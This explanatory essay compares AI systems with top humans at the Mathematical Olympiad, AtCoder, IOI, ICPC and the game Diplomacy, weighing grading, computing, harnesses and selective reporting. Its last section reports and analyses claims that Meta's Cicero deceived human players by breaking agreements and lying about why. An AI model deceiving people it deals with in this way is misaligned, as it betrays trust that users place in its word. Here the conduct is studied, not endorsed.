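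Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The minimum is 2,112 tiles, while the obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048. A solver has to find an arrangement that uses 2,112 tiles and prove that no smaller number works. Gary Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 6 of the 630 students got full marks on this problem and another 55 got partial credit.

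After the 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) announced perfect scores for their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports Xiaohongshu's statement that companies received the problems only after the pupils had finished and had to submit their answers to the organisers for grading within a set time. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the organisers graded only these two of the six perfect scores reported at the time. Even for these two, the public evidence comes mainly from the companies, so it is weaker than for Google's 35 points in 2025, which the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed by name.

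Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, obtained the other four perfect scores by giving the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. An AI marker can accept a proof with a gap, so these four scores are the least certain of the six. Jurnalul also reports that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent.

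| Olympiad and system | Score | Time | Form of answer | Graders | Pupils who scored as high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | up to 3 days a problem | formal proofs, after people translated the problems | Gowers and Myers | at least 58 of 609 |
| 2025, Google DeepMind | 35 | 4.5-hour limit | written proofs | olympiad graders | 67 of 630 |
| 2025, OpenAI | 35 | two 4.5-hour sessions | written proofs | three former medallists, for OpenAI | 67 of 630 |
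| 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 | set limit | written proofs | olympiad organisers, according to Xiaohongshu and Jurnalul | 7 of 666 |
| 2026, four models tested by Das | 42 | not stated | written proofs | AI agents | 7 of 666 |

Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the gold-medal threshold changes. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, as Gizmodo and others reported, and 29 again in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Scores also depend on the mix of subjects. All three problems that Google's systems missed in 2024 and 2025 were in combinatorics, so an exam with more combinatorics would probably have lowered their scores.

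The 2025 exam was also a poor measure because its difficulty was so uneven. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* classes the first five problems as easy to medium and the sixth as "brutal". Solving the first five showed little new, since Google's model had already solved a medium-hard problem from the US national olympiad that spring. Failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Forecasters on prediction markets had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result surprised many people, but according to Epoch AI, they had underrated what the models could already do.

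### What a perfect score hides

Das wrote after his test that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". A score of 42, the maximum, can't show that, because a system that barely solved the six problems gets the same mark as one that could have solved sixty harder ones. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. The score also doesn't distinguish the systems from the seven pupils who got 42, two of them on the US team according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat likewise says it would be wrong to write that AI outperformed all humans.

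A match between a strong program and a champion can continue until the difference in skill is clear, but an olympiad has only six problems. If a system solves all six, the interval used for the chess and Go matches puts its true success rate between 54% and 100%. Even that range overstates the evidence, because it treats the problems as equally hard. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that the median contestant in Shanghai got full marks on problems 1 and 4 and nothing on problems 3 and 6. If a strong system is certain to solve every problem except 3 and 6, only those two provide evidence of its skill, and the lower bound falls to 16%. A system that solved such hard problems only one time in six would still score a perfect 42 on about one paper in 40.

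Testing a system on many papers could get round the ceiling on scores. A system that scored 42 on many new papers in a row would be more reliable than the best pupils, even though it never outscored them on any one paper. Only about 1% of the pupils got full marks in 2026, and few could expect to do so every year. Past papers are unsuitable because their solutions are on the internet and in the models' training data, and the olympiad produces only one new paper a year. *MathArena* gathers more evidence by testing models on several competitions as each is released, though many of these are easier, so a strong system reaches the maximum score sooner.

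### The best pupils and the best mathematicians

The age limit excludes professional mathematicians. Some very strong pupils are missing too, since each country can send only six. Nat McAleese, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, guesses that about 20 American pupils are at gold-medal level in a given year and that about five of them win gold.

The pupils who compete in olympiads may be close to the best humans at solving olympiad problems under exam conditions. Google DeepMind notes that some of them train for thousands of hours, and an adult who has not practised such problems for years might well do worse. This is a guess, because nobody has organised a test that includes adult mathematicians. But the pupils are clearly not the best humans at mathematics as a whole, where the leading people are decades older and work on different questions.

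Success at olympiads is loosely correlated with success in research. Many Fields medallists represented their countries at olympiads as pupils, but the mathematician who wrote Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* missed a place on the US team and became a professor anyway. Willison (2025) quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who points out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years.

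### Attempts, hints and silence

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won olympiad gold as a boy, objected in July 2025 to simple comparisons between AI systems and contestants. He asked people to imagine a school team whose leader changed the format. The leader might give the pupils several days for each problem, rewrite the questions more conveniently, or allow textbooks and the internet. The six pupils might work together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. The leader might also submit only the best of their six answers, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Although the pupils would still write every solution, Tao thought a team that might not reliably reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these.

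Several of his changes match what developers did. The 2024 systems had days to work, and people rewrote the questions for them. Gowers, who marked their answers, wrote that pupils given that much time would "undoubtedly have scored higher", as PC Gamer's *Google’s AI solved four out of six problems* (2024) reports. Google's 2025 model explored many solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and general tips on approaching olympiad questions.

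Running many attempts can improve a score greatly. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. It gets the points only if it can pick out the correct attempt, but language models have become better at this. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its 2025 model recognised that it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, and it submitted nothing.

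The same arithmetic applies when laboratories stay silent after failing. If ten laboratories each had a 20% chance of reaching gold and only the successful ones announced their results, there would be an 89% chance of at least one announcement, and readers would not hear about the failures. For this reason, Tao refused to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

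The 2025 results suggest that testing conditions mattered a great deal. In *MathArena*'s test of publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but no model reached bronze. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* mentions a claim that the same model solved five of the six problems when its users added many steps around it. Those users said they had checked the solutions carefully, but the post's writer had not investigated how much help the model received.

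One reply is that a computer can run parallel attempts in ordinary use, so forbidding them would understate what it can do. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that almost all school pupils would still score zero with extra days, teamwork and a choice of the best answer. This is a good reply to doubts that the models can do difficult mathematics, but it does not show that they are better than the best pupils, who would also gain points from the same help. At 35 points, the models were only level with the lowest gold medallists.

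The cost of computing is now less of an objection. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, reports that in its own 2026 test a DeepSeek model reached a gold-medal score for 12 cents. A small open model from the Qwen family scored 16 points, the median pupil's score, for 23 cents. These are a vendor's figures, and some of them conflict with Das's scores for the same models. But if they are even roughly right, gold-medal scores no longer require enormous amounts of computing.

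### Official grading and its limits

In 2025 the olympiad officially cooperated with AI developers for the first time. GDN Online reports that the olympiad's judges certified the participating companies' results and asked the companies to wait until 28 July before publishing them. OpenAI did not take part in this cooperation. Its researcher Noam Brown said that the olympiad had invited the company about two months earlier to enter a formal-language version, which OpenAI declined, and had never offered it a natural-language one.

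OpenAI published its results on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. Brown said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over. Google waited until Monday and published with the board's permission. In the post *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who had helped set and grade the problems, complained that the students had had less than an hour of attention to themselves. At dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company approached the graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

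sragavan99 also called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two graders is different from using a process that everyone responsible for the olympiad has approved. Dolinar's public confirmation of Google's score goes beyond that kind of informal favour. He was equally clear about its limits. The olympiad, he said, "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used", as quoted by The Sizzle, and it could not tell whether people had helped or whether the result could be reproduced. Google's own announcement includes a similar note.

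Official grading determines whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's score was not official, but the company published its proofs, and mathematicians who read them found them much harder to follow than Google's. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had nearly qualified for the olympiad, compared them to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker.

The 2026 rules, as Xiaohongshu describes them, address more of Tao's objections. They barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among a system's solutions, but they did not bar software from choosing. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that a branch of the model achieved the perfect score with the help of a harness, which is software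 that runs a model's attempts, tests them and chooses what to submit. This harness generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them, and the version that Xiaohongshu released to the public does not include it. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu has published how many attempts its system made or how much computing it used, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Advance registration could deal with silent failures, since a company that has signed up can't pretend it never took part. The firms that cooperated in 2025 had agreed ground rules with the organisers by 16 July, before they knew their official scores. But if registration is private, only the organisers know who entered. In 2026 the pupils' scores appeared on an official scoreboard, while the first AI scores came out through company announcements, so a company with a poor result could say nothing. Publishing the list of AI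 entrants before the exam and every score afterwards would prevent this. sragavan99 wanted to go further and have an arbiter outside the companies set and publish the test conditions.

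## Programming contests

Programming contests partly avoid the mathematical olympiad's age limit and fixed maximum score, since adults can enter many of them and some set problems on which nobody reaches the highest possible score. The strongest field is probably at the World Tour Finals, which the Japanese contest site AtCoder holds every year in Tokyo. The finalists, who are among the best contest programmers in the world, compete in two divisions, one for each main kind of contest problem.

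### Exact problems and optimisation problems

In an exact problem, contestants write a program that must give the right answer to every input the rules allow, within limits on time and memory. An automatic judge runs the program on hidden test cases. A correct method is often easy to find, but making it fast enough is hard. Suppose the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of a million numbers, some of them negative. Checking every run is too slow because there are about 500 billion of them. A better program goes through the list once and works out the best sum of a run ending at each number. That sum is either the number alone or the number plus the best sum ending just before it.

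Contests differ in how they score problems with exact solutions. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a program counts only if it passes every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad, splits each problem's 100 points among subtasks, so a correct but slow program still earns some of them.

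Optimisation problems have a best answer that no one can compute in the time available. A delivery route through hundreds of stops, for example, has far too many possible orderings to check. The judge scores each program by how good its answers are. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants in the optimisation division may resubmit every five minutes, and the ranking during the contest is provisional. Afterwards AtCoder runs each entrant's last program on new inputs, so tuning a program to the provisional inputs doesn't help.

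A machine that makes many attempts can choose the best one more easily in an optimisation problem than in an exact one. In an optimisation problem, an entrant can usually calculate the score of any answer and submit the one that scores best. In an exact problem, a program can pass all the tests its writer thought of and still fail a hidden one.

### The contests of 2025

OpenAI entered a model in the 2025 AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a ten-hour optimisation contest. The model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%. The model finished ahead of every other human finalist. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model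 finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it ran without human help throughout.

A 9.5% margin can't be converted into a gap in skill, because the setters of an optimisation problem decide how many more points a better answer earns. The model also had the advantage of a tired opponent. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, had competed in several events over three days and had hardly slept.

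An OpenAI system scored at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu said that it ranked behind five of the 330 human contestants, and that the company's 2024 system had narrowly missed a bronze medal. Sixth place would be an outstanding result for a pupil, but the system still did not beat the best human contestants.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an AI system beat every human team for the first time. Teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI's system received the same problems and time limit, and an official judge evaluated its programs alongside the teams'. It solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions. The best human team,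 from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems with a total time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second. The total can exceed the contest's five hours because each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest until the judge accepted the program, plus 20 minutes for each wrong submission. Total time only affects the ranking of teams that solved the same number of problems.

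The lead over St Petersburg was only one problem out of 12, and the two sides worked under different constraints. The three members of a human team share one computer, so only one can type at a time, while a company can run several models at once on every problem. The human contestants are also university students, and many of the strongest contest programmers have already graduated.

### An agent that came first among 804 entrants

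The Tokyo company Sakana AI builds ALE-Agent, a program that uses language models from other companies to work on optimisation problems. In December 2025 the agent entered AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online contest. Sakana AI reported the following month that it finished first, ahead of 804 human participants, at a cost of about $1,300.

The problem was about a factory that makes apples. Some machines produce apples, others produce those machines, and so on up several levels. A program had to decide over 500 steps which machines to upgrade and in what order. Upgrading higher-level machines takes longer to increase apple output but increases it more, much like compound interest.

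AHC058's setters expected a two-stage solution, in which a quick method would compare many overall plans and simulated annealing would then refine the promising ones. Simulated annealing makes a random change to a plan and keeps it if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, less and less often as time runs out, so that the search doesn't settle on the first decent plan. AHC058 was difficult because small changes can't fix a plan built around the wrong machines, since each one makes the plan worse.

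ALE-Agent's program also used simulated annealing, but some of its changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. When building a plan, it assigned value to machines that were not yet running. The agent developed this program by writing several at the same time, testing them, summarising what had worked and using the summary to write the next ones. In four hours it made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute in total.

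Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because he thought a high score would require insight gained from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he wrote that he had not found the insight he had in mind, and that people had still done better at building the initial plan. He thought the agent made up for this with an overwhelming number of attempts combined with the models' reasoning. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the solution went beyond what the setters had expected.

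The win is weak evidence of the agent's general level, because its rank varies a great deal between contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st out of 1,000 in May 2025. AHC058 was its first win, and its results up to then gave it a rating of 2592, which ranked 66th among active players. An entrant that takes part regularly will sometimes meet a problem that suits it. Sakana AI published the full record along with the win, so readers can check this.

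### Both divisions in 2026

OpenAI returned to the World Tour Finals in 2026 and entered both divisions. Its models had not been good enough for the exact division the year before, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The optimisation division came first, with one problem over two days. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists twelve people, ranked second to thirteenth in AtCoder's standings. Their ratings ran from 2904 to 3332, so even the lowest was more than 300 points above ALE-Agent's. They included Dębiak's closest human rival of 2025 and yosupo, who had finished just behind ALE-Agent in AHC058. The field was therefore extremely strong, but it lacked Dębiak and the top-ranked player.

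The organisers chose an optimisation problem designed to help humans, and OpenAI's agent still won easily. Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The rules barred submissions between 10 pm and 8 am, but unless another rule stopped the agent from computing, it could have kept working while the finalists slept.

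The exact division took place the next day and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored the maximum of 8,300. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) follows the contest through Dębiak's posts and a livestream. Two hours in, OpenAI's system had failed several times at both problems D and E, though no person had solved more than one problem by then. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on OpenAI's models, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved every problem in less than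 an hour. He called D and E significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

Dębiak said that the exact problems at AtCoder's live finals take a great deal of thinking but are relatively easy to turn into code, so a machine's faster typing gives it less of an unfair advantage there than at the ICPC. The system could still attempt all five problems at once, whereas a person has to choose which to work on. Problem C was worth only 1,500 points and tour1st solved the 2,500-point D, so some of the finalists may have spent too little time on C to solve it.

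### What the entries consist of

OpenAI has published little about its 2026 entry. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that uses more computing power during the contest. Nvidia's entry, for the August 2026 informatics olympiad in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, is the best documented. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

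Contestants at the IOI get three problems on each of two days, with five hours a day, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. After each submission they learn which subtasks the program solved. Nvidia's harness used these 50 submissions in five rounds of 10:

1. The model writes 200 programs for the problem, and the harness discards those that don't compile.
2. The harness groups similar programs together and submits one from each of 10 groups, so that the submissions try different ideas.
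3. The judge returns the points for each subtask.
4. The model writes 200 new programs. This time its instructions include the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs. The harness picks those three to keep what already works, to fill gaps and to preserve variety.

For the last round, the harness generated 1,000 programs. The model also wrote code to produce test inputs and code to check that they were valid. The harness ran all the programs on 100 such inputs, ranked them with a scoring script that the model had written, and submitted the top 10. In total, the system could write 1,800 programs for each problem and submit 50.

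The harness contributed a large part of the score. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Nvidia's model averaged 304 points out of 600 with one program per problem, well below the 438.3 needed for gold. With five rounds of the harness, the same model averaged 502. The harness does not invalidate the score, since pupils also submit repeatedly and would lose points if they had only one submission.

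For the live run, Nvidia's team compressed the model so that it generated text 3.7 times as fast. With one program per problem, the compressed model averaged 52.8% of the points on the 2025 exam, down from 59.4%, but it could make many more attempts within five hours.

The system scored 535.4 points at the informatics olympiad in Tashkent. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues say they ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the contestants' time and submission limits and without internet access. They say the run was unofficial and nobody from the olympiad supervised it, so the claim depends on Nvidia's own account.

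Afterwards they ran the standard version of the harness, without the larger last round, five more times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 with a mean of 521.7, so at least one of the five runs would have finished behind Xu. But Xu's 498.27 was the highest of nearly 400 scores, and the winner of such a large field has usually scored above their own average, which makes the winning score harder to beat than that average.

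There is no comparable ICPC result for 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave 15–20 November 2026 as the dates of the next World Finals, but ICPC now lists 4–9 April 2027.

### Computing, sponsors and the internet

Contest rules limit time and submissions but hardly ever the computing behind an entry. This table lists what the developers have said about it.

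| Contest | Machine's result | Best human result | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder final, optimisation, 2025 | OpenAI, 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion | no figure given |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, sixth place | first place | no figure given |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | no figure given |
| AHC058, December 2025 | Sakana AI, first place | second place | about $1,300 |
| AtCoder final, optimisation, 2026 | OpenAI, first place | second place | no figure given |
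| AtCoder final, exact, 2026 | OpenAI, 8,300 | 4,300 | no figure given |
| IOI 2026 (unofficial) | Nvidia, 535.4 | 498.27 | up to 760 processors |

Nvidia's figure of 760 GB300 processors is a peak. If all of them had run for the full ten hours, they would have used 7,600 processor-hours, which would have cost at most $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, not counting training. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, not between entrants with equal resources.

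The missing cost figures matter for a claim that the machine could replace a programmer, because a solution that costs $100,000 in computing may not be worth buying. They don't matter for the claim that a machine can solve these problems in seven hours when the best people can't. They are also needed to compare one year with the next. OpenAI went from second place to first in the optimisation division, but without the cost of either entry, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more computing.

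According to heise online, all participants in the 2025 final worked on identical hardware that AtCoder provided. This presumably refers to the computers on which contestants worked and the judge ran their programs. A model of the kind OpenAI used needs far larger machines, which would not have been at the venue.

OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder finals in both years. A commenter on pykello's thread *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* lists the company as a sponsor of that contest too. The commenter quotes a welcome note in which OpenAI's chief scientist predicted that AI would eventually solve even the hardest contest problems. Sakana AI developed a benchmark with AtCoder and enters its contests by special permission. In each case, the organisers had a business relationship with an entrant.

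A sponsor can do little to influence the marking, because an automatic judge scores the programs. It could influence the choice of problems or the format, but in 2026 the organisers chose an optimisation problem that suited the humans, against the sponsor's interest. They also offered 600,000 yen on top of the first prize to any human who beat the machine and won. A more realistic concern is that the sponsor decides when to compete, and OpenAI stayed out of the exact division until its models were ready. But once it had entered, it couldn't hide a bad result, because AtCoder advertised the exhibition matches on its own contest pages. OpenAI's defeat in 2025 was as public as its wins in 2026. This answers much of Terence Tao's objection to olympiad results that companies announce only when they succeed.

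The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2026 system had no internet access. It therefore could not look up a similar problem or get outside help during the contest. It could still draw on what it had learned from past problems and solutions in its training data, which is far more than any person can remember. People prepare in the same way on a smaller scale. One 2026 finalist told AtCoder that he spends his holidays reviewing old problems and maintaining his own code library.

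### How far one problem or five can go

The 2026 optimisation result depends on a single problem, and the exact result on five. If OpenAI's entry had been exactly as good as each of 12 equally strong finalists, it would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of winning a given division and, if the two results were independent, about a 1 in 169 chance of winning both. An entry only as good as a typical finalist would therefore have been unlikely to win both by luck.

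It is harder to rule out that the machine was only as good as the best finalist, because an equally good entry would finish ahead of that person in both divisions about a quarter of the time. The size of the wins is stronger evidence that the machine was better. In the exact division, it solved two problems that 12 of the world's best contest programmers could not solve in seven hours. Even after two hours, when it was stuck on D and E, it had 3,300 points from the other three problems, and no human could have had more than 2,500.

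The five problems are weaker evidence of how reliably the system solves hard problems. By the method used for the chess and Go matches, solving five out of five puts its success rate between 48% and 100%. Only D and E were hard for it, and solving two out of two gives a lower bound of just 16%. The hours it spent on them suggest that they were close to the limit of what it could do, so a contest of only such problems might have been closer, or might have gone to whoever solved one first. Because the system got the maximum score, the contest also can't show how much better it could have done.

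An optimisation problem meant to favour people is a mild test of whether the machine can be made to fail. Nochide expected AHC058 to be hard for language models, and the organisers in Tokyo tried to favour humans, but machines won both contests. These setters relied on their own guesses about what machines find difficult, whereas a systematic search exposed KataGo's weakness. No one has published such a search for contest problems that OpenAI's 2026 system fails on and good human programmers solve.

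## Diplomacy and debate, where people decide who wins

Programming contests have an automatic judge, so the marks don't depend on how anyone feels about the entrant. Success in debate and in the board game Diplomacy depends on how other people respond. A Diplomacy player may get help because of a good argument, a shared enemy, or a writing style the helper likes. The final score combines these effects, so it may be unclear which ability earned it.

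### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. The number of centres a player controls determines how many armies and fleets they can keep, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. In each main turn, players negotiate privately in pairs about anything they like, then all submit orders for their units simultaneously.

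All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on an occupied region fails. If Russia has an army in Norway and England attacks it with one fleet, England needs support from another unit, such as a German fleet in Sweden. Players can rarely make progress without such help, but promises aren't binding. Germany may agree to help England and then support Russia instead.

Most games end before anyone has 18 centres. One common scoring system gives each player a share of the points proportional to the square of their number of centres. If the players finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, the leader gets 144/270, or 53%. The average share among the seven players is 14.3%.

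In Diplomacy, as in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy gives no guarantee against losing. A program trained only against itself may also learn habits that human allies don't understand or trust. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that their earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, even without messages.

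### How Cicero planned and talked

Bakhtin and colleagues, a team at Meta, built Cicero to play the full game, with negotiation in ordinary English. It joined a planning module to a language model, and worked as follows:

1. A model trained on human games predicted which orders each player was likely to give, based on the board and the messages so far.
2. The planning module adjusted these predictions, assuming that players look for good moves but stay fairly close to what people usually do.
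3. Cicero chose the orders for its own units that did best against the adjusted predictions.
4. Before writing to another player, it considered the orders that this player might plausibly give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model wrote a message that fitted both sets of orders. It had trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, each labelled with the orders it seemed to be about.
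6. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an enemy.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message, and submitted its latest orders when time ran out.

In the second step, the module gave each possible set of orders a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a, Q(a) is the share of the points that a is expected to bring, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time, with an expected share of 10%, and another move 10% of the time, with an expected share of 20%. With λ = 0.1 the module gives the better move a probability of 23%. With λ = 0.01 it predicts the better move almost every time.

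The planner took over most of the strategic work from the language model. When Cicero played England, for example, the language model wrote messages asking France for support in Belgium if the plan was to take it, or offering support if the plan was to let France have it.

### The online league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people. Players had five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. The seven players' shares add up to 100%, so anyone who averages above 25% scores more than twice the average of the others. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

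Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, coming fourth of 46 in the published table of scores. Among the 19 who had played at least five games, it was second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Eleven games are too few to show that this person was the better player, but the table also doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best human in the league.

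The best Diplomacy players may not have been in the league. In an online Q&A with Meta's team, hosted by MetaAI_Official, a commenter who claimed to have done better than Cicero in two games out of three said that Cicero's opponents varied widely in skill and that none was a top player. The commenter is anonymous, so this is weak evidence, but Bakhtin and colleagues also claim only "human-level" play. They expect that longer negotiations, with more detailed plans, would be harder for a program.

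Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that a program was in their game until the study was over, although the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. Six opponents can combine against one player, so Cicero's score might have been much lower if its opponents had known it was a program.

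### Separating strategy from persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero against people who had been told that a computer was taking part. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good. In that case they would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably stronger than these opponents. The average number of centres at the end of the game also supports this. As Austria, Cicero finished with 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, although as Italy the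 figures were almost the same, at 4.1 and 3.9.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give, and Cicero's plans were already recorded. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient carried it out without having planned it. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Software identified the attempts from the messages, and about four in five of the successes it reported were real.

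Cicero's messages may not fully explain this difference. People became good at spotting Cicero, with their accuracy rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some may have rejected its suggestions because they came from a machine. By the paper's counts, about 5% of people's messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

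Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much talking helped by running 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Talking to other copies of Cicero therefore showed little benefit, but people might respond differently.

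Bakhtin and colleagues had also tested Cicero against six copies of a program that imitated people. Cicero scored 32.0%, while a version that ignored all messages and sent none scored 10.8%. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. But removing the planned orders that guided the messages, or the filters against nonsense, did not lower the score. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so they responded to the amount of talk and hardly at all to its content. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such programs may be an unreliable way to test dialogue.

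The league games give a little direct evidence that talking helped Cicero cooperate. After negotiating, it took part in an average of 2.6 successfully coordinated supports a game, compared with 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before anyone spoke. Human players averaged 3.5, so talking helped Cicero less than it helped people, and most of its score probably came from planning. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes Jonathan May, who co-wrote the Wongkamjan study and attributes Cicero's strength to its exposure to many games and its skill at choosing moves.

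### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to, and Meta's web page about the project presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, disputes this, and Park, one of its authors, told Courthouse News that Meta's program had become "a master of deception". The survey gives examples of Cicero making a commitment it never meant to keep, breaking agreements and telling outright lies. In one game Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

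Meta's team said in the MetaAI_Official session that Cicero sometimes changes its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The design partly supports this. Cicero based each message on the orders it then intended to give, but it planned again after every message, so it could make a sincere promise and later break it. It also planned its messages only around the current turn and kept no lasting record of its commitments to allies. However, in a test on labelled examples, the filter for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan caught only about 65% of them.

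The disagreement is mainly about what counts as deception. If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, a program that forgets its promises may not deceive. If regularly giving people false beliefs and gaining from them is enough, Cicero did deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken promise either way, because the other player relied on it. By their measure, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half the broken commitments their software reported were real, though, and it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, the kind of case *AI Deception* describes.

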